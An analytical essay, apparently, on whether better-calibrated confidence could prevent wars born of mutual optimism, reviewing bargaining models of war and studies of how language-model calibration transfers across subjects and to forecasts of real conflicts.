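The strong side's 70% estimate doesn't account for its rival also being willing to fight. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that rational leaders would take this into account, and that their mutual optimism would then disappear before it could cause a war.

Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. A player who ignored the other's reasoning would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can't win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only the 6s, which can only tie, and a tie still costs the fee, so neither player ever plays.

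Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers disputes in which war requires both sides to stand firm and either side can choose a peaceful settlement, whose terms don't depend on who chose it. It assumes that the two sides start from the same beliefs and that both know when a war is about to happen. Under these conditions, they never fight. If they did fight in some set of situations, each side's chance of winning, averaged over those situations, would have to be at least as large as its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two chances add up to 1 and so do the two shares, so the costs would have to total zero or less. War has costs, so the two sides can't both be right to fight.

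The strong and weak rivals behave as the theorem predicts if the settlement is an even split. A weak side expects 20 from war, so it accepts the 50 it gets from the settlement. A strong side expects 60 from war and is tempted to stand firm. But war happens only if its rival also stands firm, which only a strong rival would do. Against a strong rival, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so the strong side also accepts the 50. The result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as certain ways of ignoring bad news, though it can fail if a leader rules out the possibility that is actually true.

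In 2011 Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay allow one side to impose peace on terms that the other finds worse than war. In Slantchev and Tarar's preferred model, a defender makes one final offer to a challenger, who either accepts it or goes to war. The defender doesn't know whether the challenger is strong or weak. A generous offer guarantees peace, while a low one costs less but leads to war if the challenger is strong. The defender makes the low offer if the probability that the challenger is strong is no higher than

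k = (h − w) / (h − w + c),

where h and w are a strong and a weak challenger's chances of winning, and c is the combined cost of war as a share of the prize.

Suppose both sides know that the defender is strong. A strong challenger would then win half the time and a weak one 10% of the time, so k = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The challenger is strong with probability 0.5, which is below k, so the defender makes the low offer. That offer is zero, because a weak challenger's 10% chance of winning 100 just covers the cost of war. Half the time the defender keeps 100, and otherwise it fights an equal, which is worth 40, so it averages 70. An offer of 40 would satisfy either type of challenger but leave the defender only 60. The defender therefore goes to war half the time, even though its belief about the challenger is perfectly calibrated.

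Fey and Ramsay had already objected that, in models of this kind, a call on a hotline could prevent the war. Once the challenger refuses, the defender knows it faces a strong opponent and would rather concede 40 than fight. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the defender could always stop an attack by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything, and the challenger would be stuck with terms worse than war.

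A defender may risk war again after its first offer is refused. Suppose the challenger is equally likely to have a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning, and has just refused an offer of 15. The defender now knows that this chance is 50% or 75%. An offer of 65 would guarantee peace and leave the defender 35. An offer of 40 would leave it 60 if the challenger accepts and a war worth 15 if the challenger refuses. That averages 37.5, so the defender offers 40.

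Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, drop the requirement that both sides agree to fight. They argue that mutual optimism is still a poor explanation for war, because war can occur without it and it doesn't always lead to war. In bargaining models, they use the term only when no division would satisfy both sides. By that definition, the defender's war with a strong challenger isn't a case of mutual optimism. The defender puts its chance of winning at 70%, and the challenger, knowing it faces a strong defender, puts its own at 50%. These add up to exactly 1.2, so a 60–40 deal would satisfy both sides, but the defender passes it up in the hope of getting more.

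Letting either side start a war alone also reverses what a rational leader should infer about the rival. Suppose the status quo is an even split, and that strong sides attack while weak ones don't. A side's choice matters only if the rival won't attack, so it should choose as if the rival is weak. For a strong side, war against a weak rival is worth 90 − 10 = 80, which beats the 50 it has now, so it attacks. For a weak side, that war is worth 40, so it stays at peace. War breaks out in three of the four pairings, including both in which the estimates add up to 1.0, whereas the same calibrated estimates led to no wars when both sides had to consent.

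Much of the dispute is about which wars to call mutual-optimism wars. Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can lead to war in other ways, and in 2011 they described their earlier assumptions as a thought experiment. Governments can usually attack without the other side's consent, so the models that allow this seem the better guide to real crises, and calibrated rivals do fight in those models.

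### Bluffing and feigned weakness

Two strong sides could avoid war by proving their strength to each other. Each would lower its estimate of its chance of winning to 50%, and they could then agree on a split. But announcing strength isn't enough, because a weak side has a reason to claim the same thing.

Suppose a weak defender admits that it is weak. Its best offer is 40, which a weak challenger accepts and a strong one refuses. The defender then keeps 60 half the time and gets nothing from a war the other half, for an average of 30. If it could convince the challenger that it was strong, either type would accept the 40, and the defender would always keep 60. Every weak defender would therefore claim to be strong, so a sensible challenger ignores the claim.

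Fearon finds this problem in the July 1914 crisis. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give such a warning whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state usually has to do something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself bring war closer.

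A state may also have proof of its strength that it can't safely show. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to nearly 150 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

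Some strong states go further and pretend to be weak. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) studies a state that would get a better deal by looking strong but would fight better if its opponent thought it weak. In the example of the strong and weak rivals, a strong challenger that proved its strength to a strong defender would be offered 40, which is what an open fight is worth to it. If hiding its strength raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a surprise attack would be worth 50, so hiding would be the better choice.

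Slantchev (2008), a set of slides, uses China's entry into the Korean War as its motivating case. American officials consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions, read the Chinese press and watched Beijing, and concluded that China would not intervene. In late November 1950, they estimated that there were at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea, when there were over 300,000 troops. Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, found the secrecy hard to explain, since a hidden army can't deter anyone.

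### Why calibration about facts does not uncover what a rival hides

Suppose you ask a language model whether a particular rival is strong. If half of all such rivals are strong and the strong ones hide it well, the calibrated answer is 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated model that knew everything published about tanks and terrain could not improve on that answer without evidence that differs between strong and weak rivals.

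Such evidence can make deals possible without any change in calibration. Suppose each side has an informant who identifies the other's type correctly 80% of the time, and the two informants' errors are independent. If both sides are strong and both reports are correct, each side's estimate of its chance of winning falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The two estimates sum to 1.16, so a deal is possible. A wrong report can block a deal between a strong side and a weak one, but over all pairings, the share with no possible deal still falls from 25% to 17%. The estimates are calibrated with or without the informants, but with the informants they better distinguish strong rivals from weak ones. A rival that could deceive the informant would undo some of this gain.

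### Which wars better calibration would prevent

Better calibration would prevent some wars that come from plain overconfidence, such as Blainey's wars of mood and nationalism. Suppose two rivals have enough information to know that they are equally matched, but each puts its chance of winning at 65%. Their estimates add up to 130%, and no deal would satisfy both. If both said 50%, they could agree on any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

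Correcting underconfidence can have the opposite effect and rule out a deal. If two strong sides each put their chance of winning at 60% instead of the calibrated 70%, their estimates would add up to 1.2 and a deal would just be possible. Recalibrating both would raise the total to 1.4, and a deal would no longer be possible.

Calibration wouldn't help when neither side can trust the other to keep a deal, because the two may already agree on the odds of winning. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and whichever side strikes first wins 65% of the time. Striking first is then worth 55 to each side, and no split of 100 gives both of them 55. Both would prefer an even split to war, but each would gain by breaking it and striking first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone causes many wars, and thinks it more often worsens other disputes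 by narrowing the range of workable deals.

He considers preventive war more common. Suppose a territory yields 10 a year, and each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole income stream is worth 100. A declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from next year, and war would cost it 10 either way. Fighting now is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only what a war would then be worth, 30 − 10 = 20, or 18 in today's terms. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 10 + 18 = 28.

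The rising state would promise to ask for less later, but nobody can enforce that promise. So the declining state attacks, even though the two agree on every probability. The declining state might have stayed at peace if it had not foreseen its decline.

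## Tests on factual questions and across subjects

Better calibration could prevent some of the wars caused by overconfidence, but only if it extends to beliefs about the rival. The closest large body of evidence comes from studies that calibrate a language model on one subject and test it on another, usually mathematics and trivia. Calibration is mostly worse on the second subject, and a good result on the first is a poor predictor of how much worse it will be.

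### From the first results to ConfidenceBench

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, can damage calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

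In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on maths problems, using a reward that gave credit only for right answers and none for expressing doubt. The model's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 53% to 57%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.30 to 0.42.

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, is a more recent test of commercial models. One author wrote all 200 questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which a rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for particular words from well-known books, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk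 on a Madrid street corner on a given day. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table gives selected results. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each would get by stating its own average accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
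| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
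| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Higher accuracy did not always come with better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than any other model, but it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score and had a higher ECE. The volunteer was less accurate than both and had the lowest ECE. The gaps among the top scores are small, though, and the leading models' scores varied by about 0.01 between runs.

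ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the last five models in the table did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. That sounds damning, but the baseline is a strange one for a model that knows something. Even perfect calibration without discrimination scores 0.21 when accuracy is 69%. Against the last column, four of the five are close to par or better, and only Flash-Lite is far off. Nearly all its answers came with a confidence near 25% or above 80%, and the number had little to do with whether the answer was right.

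Flash-Lite was also one of Google's newest models at the time, yet it did worse than the company's previous generation. Within a generation, larger models did better than smaller ones. All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, and Flash-Lite's result is a reason not to assume that the newer models are better calibrated.

Like a rival's hidden strength, the kiosk's color is a fact that the model has no way to learn. The better models handled such questions sensibly, giving about 25% confidence, which was a little too low because they guessed right more often than that. But nobody had tried to mislead them about the answer, as a rival might.

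### Whether the better-calibrated model stays ahead

The evidence is mixed on whether the model that is best calibrated on factual questions will also be the best calibrated on other subjects. This matters to a buyer choosing between models, even if calibration gets worse on a new subject.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports how well seven models judged their own answers in factual recall, logic and mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all three, at 0.08, 0.27 and 0.11. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second on facts and logic but sixth on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came fourth on facts and last on logic.

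The size of these errors is hard to interpret, because the sampling could make a strong model look poorly calibrated on an easy subject. The paper describes balancing its samples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of each. If a model gets 95% of maths problems right and gives each answer 95% confidence, a sample with 65% right answers would make it look overconfident by 30 points.

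Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a clearer reversal in *TTCL*. They trained two sizes of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to state calibrated confidence on maths problems. The larger model was better calibrated than the smaller on all five maths benchmarks but worse on all five factual ones. Its average ECE was 0.11 on maths and 0.67 on facts, compared with 0.25 and 0.60 for the smaller model.

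Finlay and colleagues' experiments show the same problem with training methods. Four ways of training the 30-billion-parameter model gave almost identical ECEs on new maths problems, between 0.022 and 0.029, but ECEs from 0.37 to 0.76 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The method that did worst on SimpleQA had the second-best ECE on maths, 0.023, because the model trained with it gave almost the same confidence every time, close to its average accuracy on maths. That confidence was far too high for SimpleQA.

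### Learning confidence from maths and using it on facts

Several teams have trained models with RLCR, a method developed by Damani and colleagues. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score for that answer. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. The method therefore rewards both correct answers and accurate probabilities.

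Three studies trained models this way on maths and then asked them factual questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the average ECE of a Qwen3 model rose from 0.105 on maths to 0.354 on facts. The other two studies both used the factual benchmarks TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The first two rows below come from Finlay and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues.

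| Model trained on maths | ECE on maths | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere 30B | 0.029 | 56% | 0.144 | 5% | 0.437 |
| Cohere 7B | 0.092 | 64% | 0.161 | 5% | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.106 | 26% | 0.599 | 3% | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.248 | 19% | 0.551 | 2% | 0.623 |

The Cohere 7B and Qwen3-8B models had nearly the same ECE on maths, but on TriviaQA one had an ECE of 0.16 and the other 0.60. Much of the difference comes from how often each was right. A model that gave 80% confidence on every subject would be overconfident by 16 points on questions it gets right 64% of the time, and by 77 points on questions it gets right 3% of the time. Transfer will therefore look good when a model is tested on questions it can partly answer and bad when it can hardly answer them, even if it has learned the same thing in both cases.

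Training on maths still helped, lowering Qwen3-8B's average ECE on the five factual benchmarks from 0.83 to 0.67. The model became somewhat less confident but remained far too confident.

Finlay and colleagues got better transfer by asking the model for two probabilities. Before it thinks, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training rewards it for matching the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right, and the training rewards it for matching the outcome. The smaller model's ECE for the second estimate was 0.028 on maths, 0.093 on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA. The larger model's ECE was almost the same on GPQA (0.025) as on maths (0.022), but it was 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA.

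They also swapped the two targets, so that each estimate was trained on the outcome meant for the other. On maths, the swap made no visible difference to the smaller model, whose ECE was 0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without. On SimpleQA, the swap raised ECE from 0.296 to 0.529. A maths test therefore could not detect what the original version had learned and the swapped one had not.

Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on factual questions and tested it on maths. Its average ECE on the five maths benchmarks fell from 0.58 to 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 it reached after training on maths itself. A likely reason is that the model gets most factual questions wrong, so training on them lowers its confidence, and it had been overconfident about maths as well. If so, a model might become less confident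 in general without getting any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in the new subject. That would improve its calibration about an adversary if it had been overconfident, but worsen it if it was already too cautious.

### Correcting the number or reading the model's activity

One can adjust a model's confidence scores afterwards instead of retraining it. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for ten scores, including stated probabilities, token probabilities and readings of internal activity. For each score, they trained a small network on one set of questions to convert the score into a probability that the answer is right, then applied the network to another set. The table gives the average ECE over the ten scores for Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral.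 SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA asks about people and things that are mostly obscure.

| Correction learned on | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Every correction learned on one question set and applied to another worked better than no correction, but none worked better than a correction learned on the same kind of question. Transfer was weakest when PopQA was involved, which the paper attributes to that set's obscure subjects. All three sets contain short factual questions, so even a small change of subject made the corrections less effective.

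Some of the ten scores changed meaning between subjects. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination. One of the internal readings had an AUROC of 0.35 on SciQ and 0.72 on PopQA, so a high score was a sign of a wrong answer on SciQ but a right answer on PopQA. A correction that learns from SciQ to treat high scores as a sign of error will tend to give right answers on PopQA lower confidence than wrong ones.

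Ni and colleagues reported the best transfer of any of these studies. They trained a small companion network to predict from Qwen3-8B's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. They trained it on the model's attempts at about 40,000 maths problems throughout the model's training, including early failures of a kind that became rarer later. The companion's average ECE was 0.103 on five maths benchmarks and 0.104 on five factual ones. On SQuAD, one of the factual sets, the model was right 32% of the time. The companion's confidence averaged 35%, while the model's own stated confidence averaged 91%.

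Although the average was steady, the results varied a good deal between sets. The ECE was about 0.03 on two of the factual sets and 0.14 on a third, so the remaining two must have averaged about 0.15. On the third set, where the model was right most often, the companion was underconfident by 13 points.

*Future Confidence Distillation*, by contrast, did not find a signal that works across subjects. Its predictor uses information from the model before it answers to estimate the output of a second predictor, which uses information from after the answer. For five open models, the average ECE was about 0.27 even when the training and test questions came from different benchmarks in the same subject, compared with 0.19 when they came from the same benchmark.

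Differences between the two studies could explain this. The companion saw the finished answer and learned from far more attempts, while the distilled predictor saw only the question and learned from at most 500 examples. Ni and colleagues offer some evidence that the training data matter. When they trained the same network only on answers from the finished model, its ECE rose from 0.120 on maths to 0.176 on facts. They also tested only one change of subject, from maths to facts, whereas *Future Confidence Distillation* looked for a signal that would work in every direction.

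### Calibration can hold while discrimination falls

Even the companion network was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on facts than on maths. Ni and colleagues trained a second version of it directly on whether each answer was right, and its AUROC fell from 0.896 on maths to 0.726 on facts. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher about nine times in ten on maths and about seven times in ten on facts. The transfer therefore looks like a success if only ECE is reported, but a partial failure if only AUROC is.

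Finlay and colleagues' smaller model was fairly well calibrated on the science questions in GPQA, with an ECE of 0.093, but its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It was right 38% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246. Giving 38% confidence on every answer would have scored slightly better, at 0.236.

Brier scores are hard to compare across subjects for a related reason. The same model scored 0.163 on SimpleQA, which is lower, and so better, than 0.246. But it answered only 5% of those questions correctly, and giving 5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.048.

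*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which covers twenty models and six benchmarks, uses "calibration" to mean discrimination, or whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A claim that calibration does or doesn't transfer may therefore be about either calibration or discrimination. A government choosing which of ten warnings about a rival to act on needs discrimination most.

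### How the question about confidence is put

Ni and colleagues also measured one trained Qwen3-8B model's confidence on the same questions in several ways, so the effect of the subject can be separated from the effect of the measurement method.

| Source of the confidence | ECE on maths | ECE on facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a probability | 0.339 | 0.612 |
| The model judges its answer true or false | 0.343 | 0.531 |
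| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.172 | 0.559 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.129 | 0.322 |
| Companion network | 0.103 | 0.104 |

In the last column, the choice of method changes the ECE by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1, a larger effect than any change of subject in the table. On facts, repeated sampling had the lowest error of the first four methods and also the best discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.739, slightly above the companion's. The companion transferred best, but it has to read the model's internal activity, so a government that rents a closed commercial model could not use it.

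A model's confidence can also be more reliable after it has tried a question than before. *Future Confidence Distillation* asked for a probability at both points. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79, and its ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11. On factual recall, the second estimate was hardly better than the first. This makes sense because working through a calculation can expose a mistake, but thinking longer about a date one doesn't know adds no evidence. A model's second estimate may therefore deserve more trust when the question is how long a rival's fuel will last, which takes calculation, than when it is whether the rival has moved its missiles.

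### What a passive test can support

Few judgments about adversaries ever get a verified answer, so methods that need few marked answers look especially useful. Srey and colleagues found that training on eight marked examples cut the ECE on TriviaQA by 12 points, compared with 17 for the full training set, though discrimination got worse. A government may well have eight verified judgments about a rival, but a rival that wants to seem harmless can behave well in all eight cases to give a false impression of how it will act later, whereas nobody arranges trivia questions to mislead in this way.

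Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. It samples 32 answers to each question and trains the model to state, as its confidence, the share that agree with its own answer. After this further training on NQ, a factual benchmark, the maths-trained Qwen3-8B's ECE on NQ fell from 0.73 to 0.29. The method assumes that answers are more likely to be right when the samples agree on them, which is reasonable for trivia. But if a rival's denials lead 30 of the 32 samples to conclude that no attack is coming, the method will train the model to state 94% confidence in that conclusion, even if the rival is planning to attack.

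Zhang and colleagues recognise a related danger, which is that training can reinforce agreement among samples until every sample gives the same wrong answer with confidence close to 100%. They guard against this by setting the targets mostly from earlier samples. This slows the feedback but doesn't help if the earlier samples already repeated the rival's story.

All these benchmarks have answers that stay the same whatever the model says, so the results only show how far calibration carries over between sets of questions of that kind. The stated confidence of one well-trained model was off by 0.025 on science questions and by 0.4 on obscure facts. None of the studies includes a rival who can react to the model, which would not necessarily make calibration worse. A model may recognise that it can't know a rival's plans and lower its confidence, as the better models did with the kiosk, or it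 may trust evidence that the rival planted. A government can't tell from a low ECE on facts which to expect, since a low ECE did not even predict calibration on other facts.

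## Scored forecasts of real conflicts by analysts and by language models

Unlike trivia benchmarks, forecasts of real conflicts involve an adversary. Researchers have scored thousands of forecasts about wars, elections and treaties, first by people and more recently by language models, and some of the results are very good. However, nearly all the scored questions are about what will happen, and a forecaster can be right about that while being wrong about what an adversary wants.

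### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts made them as part of their normal work, choosing from nine probabilities between 0% and 100%. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the team later coded what had happened.

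The analysts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. They put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and their AUROC was also 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, whereas forecasting the base rate for every event would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' calibration was good but not exact. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes propose a correction that turns 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%, which cuts the typical gap to 4.6 points. They fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. The language models in the trivia studies were mostly overconfident, and a correction that lowered the models' confidence would have made the analysts' forecasts worse.

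The results contrast with those in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts. According to Mandel and Barnes, the predictions of the best forecasters in Tetlock's study explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for those of the Canadian analysts, and Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that Tetlock's experts and the Canadian analysts had faced different tasks. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had often forecast five or more years ahead. The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers, and 96% of those forecasts looked less than a year ahead. More than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty did so in hindsight, so even the "harder"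 ones may not have been very hard. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that the Canadian study hadn't shown analysts to be well calibrated in general, just as the earlier study hadn't shown them to be hopelessly miscalibrated.

A follow-up to the Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored. It again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. The analysts did just as well on the key judgments in their reports, which the paper cites as evidence that their success wasn't due to easy topics. This evidence only partly addresses the concern, because important judgments can also be easy.

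### How many of the forecasts concerned a rival's intentions

The forecast about two countries launching a war concerns intentions, but Mandel and Barnes don't report how many of the other forecasts do. They began with 3,881 judgments, scored 39% of them and left out the rest.

About 980 of the original judgments explained past or current events, and nobody scored these. Most beliefs about a rival's motives would fall into this group. Mandel and Barnes also left out another 15% that were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). Beliefs about resolve often take this form, such as the belief that a rival will back down if sanctions continue. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 372 had no numerical probability and another 381 had ambiguous outcomes.

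Mandel and Barnes checked whether the ambiguous cases mattered by coding an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial one as 0.25 or 0.75. The Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. But this check can't reveal a serious forecasting error, because a 90% forecast of something that didn't happen scores 0.81, but only 0.16 if the outcome is coded as 0.5.

A scored forecast can include a belief about motive that the scoring doesn't test. In another of Mandel and Barnes's examples, an analyst gave a 90% chance that intense distrust between a country and a group would stop them from forming a stronger alliance. If no stronger alliance formed, the forecast counted as correct, even if the reason was that neither side had anything to offer the other.

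### Tournaments for human forecasters

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Some forecasters were consistently better than others, and they tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training in probability and working in teams were also associated with greater accuracy.

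So, at least for people, skill at forecasting some geopolitical events carries over to others. In another paper from the same year, Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Martin (2026) states in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that the project's forecasts beat those of professional analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and Mellers more cautiously attribute that claim to a newspaper column. Most of the questions were not about adversaries in the sense that matters here. Martin's example asks whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by the end of 2011. The answer depended on governments' decisions, but those governments had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about them.

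### Language models in the 2026 Middle East war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models on the war that began when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They chose eleven points in time between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check later. For each question, a model received news articles published up to the chosen point and gave a probability. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

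The score for each answer is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A model that assigns an event a probability of 80% gets 0.80 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Theme | Questions | Average score | A high-scoring question | A low-scoring question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | Will Iran retaliate? (0.88) | Will the US put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force? (0.48) |
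| Crossing of thresholds | 13 | 0.67 | Will anyone use nuclear weapons? (0.91) | Will Iran withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments? (0.18) |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | Will energy importers look for other suppliers? (0.91) | Will international navies escort merchant ships? (0.34) |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 | Will the US and Israel target Iran's new leaders? (0.86) | Will the EU or UN push for negotiations? (0.33) |

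Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable on economic questions than on ambiguous political ones, but the scores are weak evidence for this.

The score doesn't measure calibration, although the paper calls it "calibration consistency". A perfectly calibrated model would average 0.67 if it stated 79% every time and 0.79 if it stated 88% every time. The gap between political and economic questions could therefore exist simply because the economic ones had more obvious answers. The score also rewards exaggerated confidence, like the rule that gave the analyst forecasting Assad's survival a reason to claim certainty.

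The themes also don't separate beliefs about adversaries from beliefs about markets. The question of whether Iran would keep attacking oil tankers is about Iran's intentions, but it falls under the economic theme. Its average score was 0.79, the same as the political question of whether Iran's new leaders would escalate rather than negotiate.

With so few questions, a single one can change the average considerably. On average, the models gave an 82% probability to Iran withdrawing from its non-proliferation commitments, which didn't happen. Without that question, the average for thresholds rises from 0.67 to about 0.72. The question's wording may partly explain the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Iran was unlikely to withdraw formally from the treaty, yet its score implies that it gave withdrawal a 66% chance.

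The study allows a rough comparison with calibration on facts, because the model listed as Gemini 3.1 Flash is a preview of Flash-Lite, which did badly on ConfidenceBench. In this study it tied for the highest overall score, 0.75, while GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63. The scoring rewards exaggeration, which favours an overconfident model, but Flash-Lite also has the best Brier score calculated from the individual results on the seven political-signalling questions, 0.096 against 0.235 for GPT-5.4. Without the question about the EU and UN, Flash-Lite drops to third, so this is weak evidence that the ranking of models on facts doesn't carry over to conflict.

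On the day before the war, Omani mediators were reporting progress in talks between the United States and Iran while American forces gathered in the region. That day, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran, but also a 60% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force. These answers are hard to reconcile, even though the questions aren't exact opposites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 90% and 36%, putting more weight on the military build-up. Whether or not the talks were a deliberate distraction, a model that took them at face value would have put a lower probability on the attack.

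### Escalation in neglected conflicts

The Middle East gets a lot of press coverage, and models may do worse on conflicts that get less. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event. Myanmar had 0.29 and Israel had 63.9. She asked two models whether a country's deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test used 660 held-out cases, 132 of which were escalations.

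Nemkova measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. A higher score is better. She compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that used eleven facts about recent violence but not the country's identity.

| Method | F1, all cases | F1, least covered countries | F1, most covered countries |
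|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.000 |
| Always answering yes | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with recent event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.188 |

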